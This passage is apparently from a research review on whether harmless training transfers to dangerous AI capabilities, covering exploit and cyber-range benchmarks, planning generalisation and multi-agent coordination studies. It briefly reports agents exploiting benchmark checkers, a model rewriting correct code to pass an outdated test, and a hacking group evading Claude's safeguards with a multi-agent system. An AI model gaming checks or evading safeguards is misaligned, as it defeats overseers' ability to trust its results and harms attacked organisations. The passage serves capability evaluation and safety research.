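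Mythos Preview was far better at developing exploits than Claude Opus 4.6, which was released only a few months earlier. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's results on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in real software into working attacks. Within two hours per task, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks using the intended flaw, while Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine in 21 cases. No other model did so in the standard harness.

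Anthropic's explanation is plausible because programming and hacking overlap. To fix a fault, a programmer has to reproduce it, trace its cause and write a test that triggers it. An attacker does all of this too, then works out how to use the fault to take control of the machine. Anthropic likewise says that the improvements that help the model repair flaws also help it exploit them.

But a company could truthfully say that it hadn't explicitly trained a model to have these abilities even if the pretraining data contained thousands of security manuals or some of the coding exercises involved repairing security flaws. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, goes further than Anthropic's words quoted above and reports that Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks. Outsiders can't check how much of the training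 was harmless.

Training also wasn't the only change, since Mythos Preview is larger than its predecessor, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Mythos #3*. A larger model might be better at hacking even if trained on exactly the same data. Anthropic's system card, the technical document published with the model, shows that scores also rose sharply on many other benchmarks. We would expect this from a general improvement, but we can't tell which part of that improvement mattered for hacking when so much improved at once.

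The gains were also uneven, even within hacking. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and found that the model's ability to exploit flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It was unclear how much better the model had become at finding flaws in practice.

Progress in biology is harder to judge, but Mythos Preview seems to have improved there too. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a digest of the system card, describes a trial of how much the models helped with virology protocols. The protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Opus 4.6. This result contradicts the AI critic Gary Marcus, whom Mowshowitz quotes as saying that Mythos was no better at biology than the previous model and was "tuned to particular things". By this measure, the model still improved far less at biology than at exploiting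 software. This would make sense if most of the general improvement was in programming, which is much closer to hacking than to laboratory work.

### What the newest models can show

AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found it about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI, whose view is similar to Anthropic's, increasingly sees such abilities as a by-product of general progress in autonomy and programming, rather than something developers explicitly train for.

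In December 2026, AISI published results for three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no weak route planted for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke in during every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the median times and costs.

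| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so Sol's failures shouldn't be read as refusals. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, as if an intruder already had a foothold. It also reports that the network had automatic defences but no security staff watching it, so the test couldn't show whether the models would have escaped notice. AISI thinks Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

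The way the Astra models broke into the network supports the idea that general abilities matter for hacking. According to AISI, the models carried out "original and experimental security research". They formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired the tools they needed. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its ranges before. A model could learn to work like this from scientific problems or ordinary programming, and then use the same methods on a network.

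Improved general reliability alone could also produce a sudden jump in results. Suppose a hypothetical attack has 30 steps, any failure ends it, and a model completes each step 80% of the time. The chance of completing the whole attack is 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1%. If better general skills raise the success rate for each step to 99%, that chance rises to about 74%. An evaluator who saw only the final results might conclude that the model had learned to hack, when it had only become more reliable. Real agents can recover from failed steps, so the true effect would be less extreme.

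None of this shows that harmless training caused the improvement. Between major models, a developer can change the model's size, pretraining data, RL tasks and amount of security practice all at once. AISI's test measured the combined effect of these changes, and more runs on Zero Energy would not separate the causes.

OpenAI trains some models on security, so we can't assume that a new OpenAI model got better at hacking without any security training. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol at finding previously unknown flaws in open-source software and judging how serious they were, which OpenAI attributes to specialised training. We can learn more about the effect of training from this comparison than from the one between Sol and Astra, because GPT-5.6-Cyber began as Sol.

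Other tests confirm that GPT-6 Astra was a broad improvement on Sol, though they have the same limitation. Irregular found that success on its challenges with real software and hardware rose from 14% to 63% at the easy level and from 17% to 39% at the hard level. On simulated attacks that a model must carry out from start to finish, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. But Irregular found hardly any improvement at evading detection, and neither model solved any of the challenges in Irregular's hardest category.

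A general-purpose model can be much better at hacking than its predecessor, whether or not its developer intended that. So a developer can't skip hacking tests just because the latest training was in programming or science.

### Why scores rise together

Another way to look for a link between harmless and dangerous skills is to check whether models that are good at programming are also good at hacking and biology. Ren and colleagues made an early comparison like this in *Safetywashing* (2024). They collected dozens of models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. To give each model a single score for general capability, they calculated the first principal component, the weighted combination of test scores that varies most between models. Models with higher general scores also tended to answer more questions correctly on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to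 biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

That study is now mostly of historical interest, because its models were far weaker than today's and answering a multiple-choice question about hacking is very different from breaking into a network. But later work has found the same broad pattern. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Epoch AI, 2025) found that one general dimension explained much of the variation in models' scores across many benchmarks. A second, weaker dimension separated models that were relatively good at working as agents but worse at mathematics and vision, a profile typical of Anthropic's Claude models.

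Epoch AI pointed out two possible reasons for the general dimension. Skills might generalise from one field to another, or developers might be working on every field at once. Either would produce the same correlation.

A simple model shows why. Let G stand for the resources behind an AI model, such as its size and the amount of computing used to train it. Suppose that its hacking score is H = aG + e and its biology score is B = bG + f, where a and b are positive, and e and f are unrelated to G and to each other. Across many AI models, the covariance of the two scores is then

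Cov(H, B) = ab · Var(G).

The correlation between biology and hacking skills across models is positive whenever some developers have more resources than others, even if practising biology has no effect on hacking. Finetuning changes one model while its size and pretraining stay the same, so the correlation doesn't predict the effect of finetuning.

Three companies might spend $1 million, $10 million and $100 million on training, each devoting a tenth of the money to hacking and a tenth to biology. The company that spends the most will probably have the best model in both fields, and the one that spends the least the worst, so scores in the two fields will be correlated. If the top spender then moved its biology budget to hacking, its next model might well get better at hacking and worse at biology. Someone who relied on the correlation would have expected both scores to rise.

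In the Cyber-Zero results, the hacking scores of ordinary Qwen2.5 models rose with size, from 10.8% for the 7B model to 14.9% for the 14B and 23.2% for the 32B. Larger models are usually better at programming too, so the two skills would appear closely linked across these three models. Yet a 32B model trained specifically to repair software scored only 12.7%, less than the ordinary 14B model. It was built from a different starting model, which may explain some of the gap, but the extra programming training clearly didn't have the effect the correlation would suggest.

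Correlations are better suited to forecasting. If a new model does much better than its predecessors on general tests, it will probably also be better at hacking, so evaluators can prepare harder tests before it arrives. This forecast works whether the cause is transfer, size or security practice. It is less reliable for a finetuned model, especially one trained on a single task, because its strengths may no longer follow the usual pattern.

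To measure transfer, researchers need to train a model in a harmless field and run the same dangerous-capability test before and after. They also need to keep security material out of the training data, which is difficult because so much ordinary programming involves finding and fixing flaws. RL experiments on coding tasks and office work use this before-and-after design, although hacking is not their main focus. Kaunismaa, Hughes and colleagues found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) that training on harmless chemistry closed about 40% of the gap between open-weight models and a stronger model in hazardous chemistry.

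## Does planning improve along with the trained skill?

Breaking into a company's network and preparing its annual budget both take many steps that depend on one another, so a model that learned to plan in one field might also plan better in the other. If so, training on hacking could make a model more dangerous in fields outside computing, and training on office work could make it a better hacker.

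"Planning" can mean two different abilities. Formal planning means finding a sequence of permitted actions that leads from a known starting point to a known goal, with all the rules given in advance, as in a sliding-block puzzle. Staying on course means finishing a long task whose details become clear only during the work, without forgetting a requirement, repeating the same steps or stopping too early.

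Hacking depends mostly on pursuing a goal while revising the plan after each discovery, because an intruder seldom knows a network's layout at the start. In one privilege escalation experiment listed by He and colleagues, adding a reflection step to the harness raised the success rate from 33% to 66%. Formal planning is also useful in hacking. ChainReactor, which they also list, uses a conventional planning algorithm and no language model to find chains of steps for privilege escalation. It found 16 such chains on cloud systems from Amazon and DigitalOcean.

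### Formal planning in familiar and new puzzles

Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, finetuned Qwen3 1.7B, a very small open-weight model, on puzzles from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Each type of puzzle, or domain, has its own objects and actions. In a transport puzzle, for example, "move truck1 depot1 depot2" moves truck1 from depot1 to depot2, and works only if the truck is at depot1.

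The team generated 4,000 puzzles in each of ten domains, had a conventional planning program solve them, and used SFT to teach the model to imitate the solutions. Another program then checked the model's plans for new puzzles. A plan counted as valid only if every action obeyed the rules and the last one achieved the goal.

On 1,000 new puzzles from the ten domains used in training, 82.9% of the model's plans were valid, but none were valid on 500 puzzles from two other domains.

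The team also tried three changes to the training. They replaced the names of objects and actions with arbitrary symbols such as a_0 and o_7, so that the model would have to learn from a puzzle's structure instead of the meanings of words. Separately, they wrote the plans in a shorter format, without timestamps and brackets. Finally, they trained a model briefly on the short format and then used RL, with full reward for any plan that reached the goal, even if it differed from the conventional program's solution.

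| Training | Practised domains | New domains |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on ordinary plans | 82.9% | 0% |
| SFT with arbitrary names | 71.4% | 0% |
| SFT on the short format | 72.2% | 0% |
| Short format, then RL | 78.1% | 0% |

New names and a new format leave the puzzle unchanged, yet each lowered the model's score by more than ten points. In one domain, the score fell from 98% to 0% with arbitrary names. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, it fell from 90% to 4% with the short format. A model that had learned the logic of these puzzles should have scored higher. The test with arbitrary names was especially hard, though, because the symbols changed from puzzle to puzzle and the model could never learn what one meant. RL brought the Blocksworld score back up to 92% but did not improve scores in the new domains.

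In the new domains, the model's plans were mostly well formed and seldom broke the rules, but they went in loops or wandered without getting closer to the goal. So the model could write legal actions for an unfamiliar puzzle but couldn't choose the ones that led to the goal. The RL reward may have encouraged some of the wandering, since a plan that followed the rules but missed the goal still earned a reward of 0.1.

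The model had no successes in 250 attempts per domain, so its true success rate in each is probably below about 1.5%. Larger models might do better. Belcamino and colleagues trained one small model, ran each version once and used only two new domains. They suggest that general planning skill might need far more varied practice. They don't report how the starting model did on the new domains, so we can't tell whether the training left its formal planning unchanged or made it worse. Its success rate there was probably near zero, because RL applied directly to the starting model earned almost no reward.

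An attacker who needs formal planning can also give a model a conventional planning program as a tool, so a failure like this 0% score would hinder an attack less than it might seem to.

### Office practice and a programming test

Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers, has studied the other kind of planning. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) finetuned Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model with 122 billion parameters, on 363 long office tasks, none of which was a software-engineering task. The tasks covered work such as editing spreadsheets, searching the web, planning schedules and managing files, and often combined several of these.

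A successful attempt usually took 30 to 40 turns. The team broke one such attempt down into 53 separate goals, nested up to ten levels deep. A program checked each attempt's final result against a list of criteria, and the attempt passed only if it met all of them.

The starting model rarely completed a task, so the team first used SFT on 3,000 successful or nearly successful attempts by Kimi K2.6, another open-weight model. The team then ran RL on the same 363 tasks, giving partial credit for each criterion met.

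*Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) reports results on a wider set of tests for the same training run. All scores in the table are pass@1.

| Test | Type of work | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out office tasks | Same types of work as in training | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks with many tools | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| τ²-Bench | Helping simulated customers | 54.8% | 60.1% |
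| BFCL-V4 | Calling software functions correctly | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Resolving issues in real software | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Difficult work at the command line | 44.9% | 47.7% |

The gain on SWE-Bench Pro is the most interesting because software engineering is the subject furthest from office work. The test has 731 tasks, so a gain of 5.8 points means the model solved about 42 more. If we treat the two scores as independent samples, the true gain is probably between about 1.5 and 10 points, so luck with individual tasks is unlikely to explain it. The gain on Terminal-Bench 2 is too small for us to conclude much from it. Toolathlon is a less independent test than the others because the office tasks reused some of its tools and the team considered its scores when choosing the starting model and the teacher.

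On BFCL-V4, scores rose by about five points on the multi-turn and agentic parts and fell slightly on two others. We would expect roughly this pattern if the training mainly taught the model to manage longer tasks.

### Four behaviours that keep a task on course

Ritchie and colleagues argue that practice on office tasks improved four general behaviours. They illustrate these behaviours with an imaginary review of a company's software subscriptions, in which an agent must recommend which contracts to renew, renegotiate or cancel.

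- Goal formation is choosing the right thing to do next. Converting every contract to a monthly cost looks sensible, but it can hide the fact that an annual contract renews next week.
- State construction is gathering the relevant facts and keeping hold of them. An agent might notice that most activity on a tool comes from automated accounts, then compare only human logins and conclude that hardly anyone needs the tool.
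- Goal stability is keeping to the main requirements while solving a smaller problem. Cancelling a cheap tool might close a gap in the budget but break another tool that depends on it.
- Verification is checking the result against the world. A list of subscriptions taken from the finance department's workbook can look complete while leaving out everything that employees bought on their own cards.

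To see what the training had changed, the team compared both models' attempts at the same tasks. One held-out office task required the model to choose only second-year courses. The starting model wrote down this rule and excluded STAT1010, a first-year course, but later picked it anyway while fixing an overloaded semester and claimed that every course met the rule. The finetuned model chose ENG2010 and moved another course to make room.

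The starting model made a similar mistake on SWE-Bench Pro. It had to make a program preserve certain control characters, and at first it did so correctly. It then found an old test written for the previous behaviour and changed its correct code to pass that test. The finetuned model recognised that the old test no longer applied. In both tasks, the starting model understood the requirement but stopped following it while fixing something else.

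### How often did the behaviour change?

Examples like these can't show how common the improvement was. Ritchie and colleagues examined 103 tasks that the starting model failed and the finetuned model passed. They had Claude Opus 4.8 trace each failure to the first clear mistake, checked its reports against the original records, and developed the four categories as they went. They acknowledge that choosing cases by their outcome shows what success looked like but not how often each behaviour occurred.

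The choice also leaves out the tasks on which training made things worse. Of the 103 pairs, 77 came from SWE-Bench Pro, where the overall gain was only about 42 tasks. If the pairs came from the scored runs, the finetuned model must have failed about 35 tasks that the starting model had solved. In those, the starting model may have been the one that kept to the requirements. (Some pairs probably came from other runs, since they include 12 newly passed office tasks and the finetuned model's score of 27.5% amounts to only 11 of 40.)

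The team also measured behaviour on all 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, whether or not the model solved them. This is better evidence.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that ran a formal test | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Share of retrieved text the model had already seen | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| Average lines of code added | 415.5 | 111.7 |
| Average number of files changed that the official solution also changed | 2.69 | 3.08 |
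| Attempts with an edit after a passing test | 5.9% | 12.9% |

The finetuned model tested its work about twice as often, reread less, and made much shorter changes that were more often in the right files. Together, these are good evidence that it worked in a more organised way. The only evidence about goal stability comes from the individual cases.

Running a test is also partly a habit, and the model may not have made good use of the results. It ran tests in almost three quarters of its attempts and solved about a quarter of the tasks. After finetuning, more attempts contained an edit after a passing test, and Ritchie and colleagues suggest that this is because tests guided the work more often. But if the last row covers all attempts, nearly all of the increase comes from running tests more often, since such edits occurred in about 16% of the attempts with a test before finetuning and 18%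 afterwards.

### What else could explain the gain?

Practice at typing commands could also have helped the model repair software, even if its planning stayed the same. The office tasks included no software engineering, but Mehta and colleagues list command-line work among the task categories.

The training also rewarded effort directly. An attempt that met less than half of the criteria could still earn up to 0.40 for making at least six tool calls, using more than three different tools and finishing normally. An attempt that did all three earned 0.40 whether it met none of the criteria or four out of ten. This could have taught the model to keep working and hand something in, which would raise scores on many evaluations. The team never trained a version without this reward, so we don't know how much it contributed. It can't directly explain the increase in software testing, since it wasn't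 based on testing.

The teacher, Kimi K2.6, is another possible source of the improvement. It may have had better working habits than the starting model, and SFT on 3,000 of its attempts would have passed on some of those habits. In that case, the model would have learned by copying a more organised agent, so the structure of the office tasks would matter less. The team did not test the model's behaviour after each training stage.

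Ritchie and colleagues didn't train a control model for an equal amount on something else, such as short office tasks that need little planning. If such a model had improved just as much on SWE-Bench Pro, training on long tasks would not have been what mattered. They also didn't compare office practice with an equal amount of programming practice, which might have helped more.

All the results come from one training run, so a repeat might show a larger or smaller gain. When the team trained the model on the same tasks a second and third time, performance stopped improving and then fell, much as it did in the Vienna study of privilege escalation.

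Surge AI has a commercial interest in showing that its tasks teach general skills. Its researchers acknowledge most of these weaknesses, but an independent replication would be more useful than another test of the same model.

### Can programming practice teach "a way of finishing work"?

Surge AI's next study removed one of these explanations by using RL alone, so the model had no teacher to copy. In October 2026, Mehta and colleagues reported training Kimi K2.7 Code this way on 1,700 programming tasks. Its pass@1 rose on all six outside benchmarks. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for each gain, roughly the range of true gains consistent with the result.

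| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After | Interval for the gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 2.5 to 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% | −3.2 to 42.3 |

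Three of the six intervals include zero, so none of those three benchmarks establishes a gain on its own. The combined estimate is a gain of 7.0 points, with an interval from 3.0 to 11.0, so the results taken together are very unlikely to be chance. This estimate counts Terminal-Bench 3 and 4 only once, because version 4 is a revision of version 3.

SWE-Marathon is the most relevant benchmark for staying on course during long tasks. Its tasks include building whole software products, and experts estimated that some would take a person up to 400 hours. According to *SWE-Marathon* (2026), logged attempts average 27.2 million tokens. The finetuned model solved five of the 20 tasks, compared with one before finetuning, even though it had never trained on tasks that long. A gain of four tasks is encouraging but far from conclusive. In the original study, agents tried to exploit the environment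 or the checker in 13.8% of attempts, so the benchmark needs its extra checks against shortcuts.

Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model learned "a way of finishing work" and that it already had most of the programming knowledge it needed. In one of their examples, a task with 20 requirements, the starting model built nearly the whole feature but put two functions in the wrong place, contrary to requirement 18, and failed 16 of the 137 checks. The finetuned model passed them all. Another task was to write a program that decompresses files, with no existing compressor to test it against. The finetuned model wrote its own compressor, used it to make test files and checked that the decompressor recovered the originals.

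The team traces these habits to the training tasks. The model couldn't see the checks used to grade its work, so it had to decide for itself what to test. Missing a requirement lowered the reward, and breaking an existing feature cancelled the reward. RL could plausibly teach thoroughness this way, but the team didn't change any of these conditions to see whether the habits would disappear.

The finetuned model needed fewer steps than the starting model, so its improvement didn't come simply from working for longer. The median fell from 150 steps to 98 on DeepSWE and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3. The model also improved by more than 14 points on both benchmarks that used an unfamiliar harness, so it had learned more than the routines of the training harness.

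But the study both trained and tested the model on programming, so it can't show whether the habits extend to other work. The paired examples again come from tasks that the model solved only after finetuning. The team trained the model once and didn't train a control on an equal amount of unrelated data. Better knowledge of programming could therefore explain some of the gain, even if thoroughness explains the examples.

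Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 3 both include some security tasks, but Mehta and colleagues give only overall scores. Separate scores for the security tasks would be a small, direct test of whether programming practice improves hacking.

### Which kinds of practice carry over?

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues at Meta (2026) got much less encouraging results from training a small model on one kind of task at a time. They used RL to train Llama 3.1 8B in one of four text-based environments, then tested it in the other three. In WebShop, the model searches an online shop for a suitable product. ALFWorld simulates household chores, and SciWorld simulates laboratory experiments. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target without getting it stuck.

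The table shows success rates outside the practised environment, averaged over three repetitions. The starting model had already been through some SFT, because without it the model almost never succeeded in SciWorld.

| Practised environment | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | – | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
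| WebShop | 17.0% | – | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | – | 13.0% |
| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | – |

All 12 scores in this experiment are lower than the starting model's, so the practice that "carried over" best was the one that lowered scores the least.

Sokoban is a small formal planning puzzle. Practice in shopping, household chores or laboratory work lowered the model's score on it, although all three require a series of actions. In runs without the earlier SFT, the score stayed roughly level, moving from 12.5% to 12.8% after WebShop and 14.0% after ALFWorld. Practice as an agent did not make the model much better at formal planning in either case.

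Liu and colleagues looked for properties of the environments that could explain why practice in some of them did less damage. They considered the amount of information in each state, measured by the average number of characters describing it, and planning complexity, estimated from the average number of steps per attempt.

| Practised environment | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | Rank for keeping other skills |
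|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 1 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 2 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 3 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 4 |

Training in the two environments that scored fairly high on both measures did the least damage. Realism mattered less. The model did better in SciWorld after training in Sokoban (13.0%) than after training in ALFWorld (10.0%), even though ALFWorld is more realistic than Sokoban and much more like SciWorld.

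A simpler explanation would be that the model changed less during SciWorld training, since it improved less there than in the other environments. To check this, the team trained the model for longer in SciWorld and Sokoban. Its scores in the practised environments rose a lot, and its other scores mostly fell a little further. Even so, training in SciWorld or Sokoban still led to better scores in unpractised environments than training in WebShop or ALFWorld.

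The evidence about planning complexity is weak because it comes from only four environments, and ALFWorld's average attempt was only two steps shorter than Sokoban's. The team also counted every failed attempt as 50 steps, the maximum, so the measure partly reflects how often the model failed. They didn't try to change planning complexity directly because this would have changed the tasks.

Adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, increases the amount of information without changing the task. With the same starting model as in the table, this raised the combined score in the unpractised environments by between 6% and 33% of its previous value. After WebShop practice with the extra text, the model scored 25.8% in ALFWorld, above the starting model's 21.9%. The effect of information is therefore supported by an experiment, but the effect of planning complexity is supported only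 by a correlation.

Writing out its reasoning also helped the model keep its other skills. After training on ALFWorld without written reasoning, it completed only 1.0% of WebShop tasks, compared with 30.5% when it reasoned in writing during both training and testing. The difference was much smaller in ALFWorld, where its score rose by 51 points without written reasoning and 61 with it. Testing only in ALFWorld could therefore have missed most of the loss of other skills.

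These losses are hard to reconcile with Surge AI's gains on every outside benchmark. Surge AI used much larger models and, in the office study, 27 categories of task instead of one environment. Its tasks were also long and full of information, the kind of practice Liu and colleagues recommend. Any of these differences might explain the conflicting results, and nobody has varied them one at a time. Model size and task variety might also explain the result of the formal planning study, which used a very small model and only ten types of puzzle.

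### Has anyone tested planning after hacking practice?

No published study appears to have measured a model's general planning ability before and after training on hacking. The closest experiments measure planning within hacking, or success at long attacks that require planning as well as other skills.

Pen-Strategist's plans improved greatly, but this was planning within hacking. The model only had to choose the next move, so it didn't have to keep track of a long task. Ginige and colleagues also tested it on nearly 2,000 multiple-choice questions about CTF challenges, and training raised its score from 72.4% to 85.7%. The benefit therefore extended to another format, but because these questions were also about hacking, they don't show whether it extended to other fields.

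They also asked 12 security experts to rank plans by their trained model, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The experts ranked the trained model first slightly more often than Claude, by 3.4 percentage points. Each expert ranked plans for five scenarios, so the difference is about two rankings out of 60. The experts didn't see plans from the starting model, so the survey can't show how much the training helped.

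*xOffense* (2025) comes closer to measuring progress through a long attack. It divides each penetration test into subtasks. Qwen3 32B completed 23.0% of them, and the finetuned version completed 60.9%. On the most realistic group of targets, the share rose from 9.8% to 21.1%. A model can complete more subtasks by planning better or by knowing the right commands. Some of the gain may also come from the harness, since xOffense is a complete system with several agents.

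Most hacking tests make it even harder to separate planning from other skills, because they record only whether the whole task succeeded. PentestEval, by He and colleagues, is an exception that splits penetration testing into 346 smaller tasks from different stages. Models scored 0.41 on average and were weakest at deciding which attack to attempt and at writing the exploit. An evaluator could run PentestEval before and after training a model on hacking to see which of these weaknesses the training reduced.

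Other hacking experiments offer only hints about whether training helps models stay on course. SFT on simulated hacking sessions made Qwen3 repeat itself less, but the researchers measured this only on hacking tasks. After OpenAI trained gpt-oss on hacking, the model still misjudged its time and gave up too soon. PrivEsc-LLM 4B learned to work quickly on familiar weaknesses but kept repeating failed steps in the Docker scenario. This resembles the looping plans in unfamiliar puzzles and suggests small models may stay on course only in the kinds of task they have practised.

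Outsiders could test this now, because Normann and colleagues' PrivEsc-LLM 4B and its starting model, Qwen3 4B, are both publicly available. Surge AI's office tasks would probably be too hard for models of this size, but both could attempt formal puzzles and shorter office tasks in the same harness. A third copy of Qwen3 4B, trained for just as long on something unrelated to hacking, would show whether any difference came from hacking practice or from further training of any kind.

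## Does coordination with other agents improve?

An attacker can run many copies of a hacking model at once, so the danger depends partly on how well the copies work together. No published study appears to have measured their coordination before and after hacking training. In experiments on other subjects, models trained alone usually became more useful to a group on the tasks they had practised, but sometimes made the group much worse on new tasks. Training that rewarded the group's result carried over better to new tasks.

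### Four things to measure

Agents coordinate when they divide work, pass on information, check one another's results and agree on joint actions. An evaluator can count all of these. If four agents attack the library's network, for example, the evaluator can count how often two of them scan the same machine and how many passwords found by one agent reach another that needs them. The evaluator can also count how many reported weaknesses a second agent confirms and how often one agent changes something another relies on.

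Four agents that never communicate can outscore one agent because they get four attempts, as in pass@4, so a higher group score doesn't prove coordination. A fair comparison gives agents working separately the same total time and tokens as the team.

Hacking suits teams because agents can examine different machines or try different ideas at the same time. *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (Shao, Rani et al., 2025) tested seven models in D-CIPHER, a harness that splits CTFs among planning and executing agents. The best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, solved 38 of 50 challenges, but the researchers didn't test the models alone, so we can't tell how much dividing the work helped. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which teams of agents exploited previously unknown flaws substantially more often than single agents did. The Cooperative AI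 Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how the hacking group GTG-1002 used a multi-agent system to get around Claude's safeguards in an espionage campaign.

### Learning to debate

*MAPoRL* (Park, Han et al., 2025) used RL to train small models to discuss a question over three rounds. Each agent answered, read the other answers and could then revise its own. A separate model scored each answer by its estimated probability of being correct. An agent's reward combined the score of its own answer with the scores of all agents' later answers, so it could be rewarded for helping the others.

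Park and colleagues mainly used Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.4 billion parameters. They trained it in pairs and tested it in groups of three that decided by majority vote. To see whether the skill carried over to other tasks, they trained on school mathematics and tested on questions about whether one statement follows from another, then did the reverse.

| Practised on | Tested on | Round 1, both versions | Round 3, starting model | Round 3, trained model |
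|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | Mathematics | 67.7% | 64.0% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Statements | 48.2% | 46.8% | 50.7% |

Discussion lowered the starting model's score and raised the trained model's. In mathematics, nearly half of the 8-point gap between them in round 3 comes from the trained model avoiding that loss. When the models answered alone, training made almost no difference, even on the kind of question they had practised. In mathematics, the starting model scored 60.9% alone, and two trained versions scored 60.4% and 61.1%. The models had therefore learned something about using other agents' answers rather than more mathematics.

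Park and colleagues tried imitation by using the best 1,280 of 12,800 discussions between untrained models for supervised finetuning, but the group's final score in mathematics fell by about 11 points. Imitation worked well in the Vienna study of privilege escalation, but the teacher there was much stronger than the student.

Park and colleagues also conclude that training a model alone isn't enough to make it collaborate. Their evidence for this is a simplified mathematical game with no language models in it. In the two-turn version, a player does best to collaborate only if

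(R_syn − R_ind) · π ≥ R_ind − R_col,

where π is the chance that the partner collaborates, R_syn is the reward for successful joint work, R_ind is the reward for working independently, and R_col is the smaller immediate reward for collaborating. With invented rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0.4, collaboration pays only if the partner collaborates at least half the time. A player who trains with an unhelpful partner therefore learns to work alone, while two players who learn together can both become helpful. This is a plausible reason to train models jointly, but the result depends on the chosen rewards.

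### Does skill gained alone carry over?

*Compositional RL* (Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison with real models by training Qwen 3.6 27B with RL in two ways. One rewarded the model for its own correct answers. The other rewarded it when it and three larger models, which stayed fixed during training, gave a good final answer as a group. The table gives the group's average score on eight tasks, including science questions, programming and drug design.

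| How the group combined its work | Untrained | Trained alone (better of two methods) | Trained for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking and merging answers | 57.2 | 58.8 | 62.0 |
| Debate | 57.4 | 60.3 | 61.4 |
| Running several models and combining their outputs | 59.2 | 61.0 | 64.6 |

Training a model alone also improved the group's performance on practised tasks, though less than training it in the group did. The exceptions included a multilingual test, where training alone raised the model's own score by 6.2 points but lowered the group's by 3.6.

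On new tasks, the difference was much larger. On olympiad mathematics problems, the two versions trained alone lowered the group's score by 20 and 25 points compared with the untrained model, while the version trained for the group raised it by 7.5. Feng and colleagues suggest that the problems were too hard for the model to solve by itself, and that being trained alone had taught it to keep trying anyway. They didn't test this explanation. The changes in the mathematics score are all multiples of 2.5 points, which would fit a test of 40 problems, so the gain may amount to only three problems. The losses would be eight and ten problems, which are harder to attribute to chance. In computational biology, the version trained for the group raised the score by 4.8 points, while one of the versions trained alone made no difference.

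It might seem that the trainers should reward the model for the group's score R minus b, the score its partners would get without it. But this kind of RL already subtracts the average reward of several attempts at the same question, and b is the same for all of them:

(Rⱼ − b) − average(R − b) = Rⱼ − average(R).

The trainers therefore only had to reward the group's result and never had to run the partners alone.

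Feng and colleagues also measured how much a group's score dropped when they removed one model. In 12 of 15 comparisons, this drop had no significant relationship with the removed model's individual score. Removing a strong model changes little if another strong model in the group knows the same things, so this result doesn't mean that strong models are poor partners.

The groups in this study mostly combined several answers to one question. They didn't divide a long job the way a team of hackers would, so the results are better evidence about using other agents' answers than about dividing work.

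### Practice at sharing information

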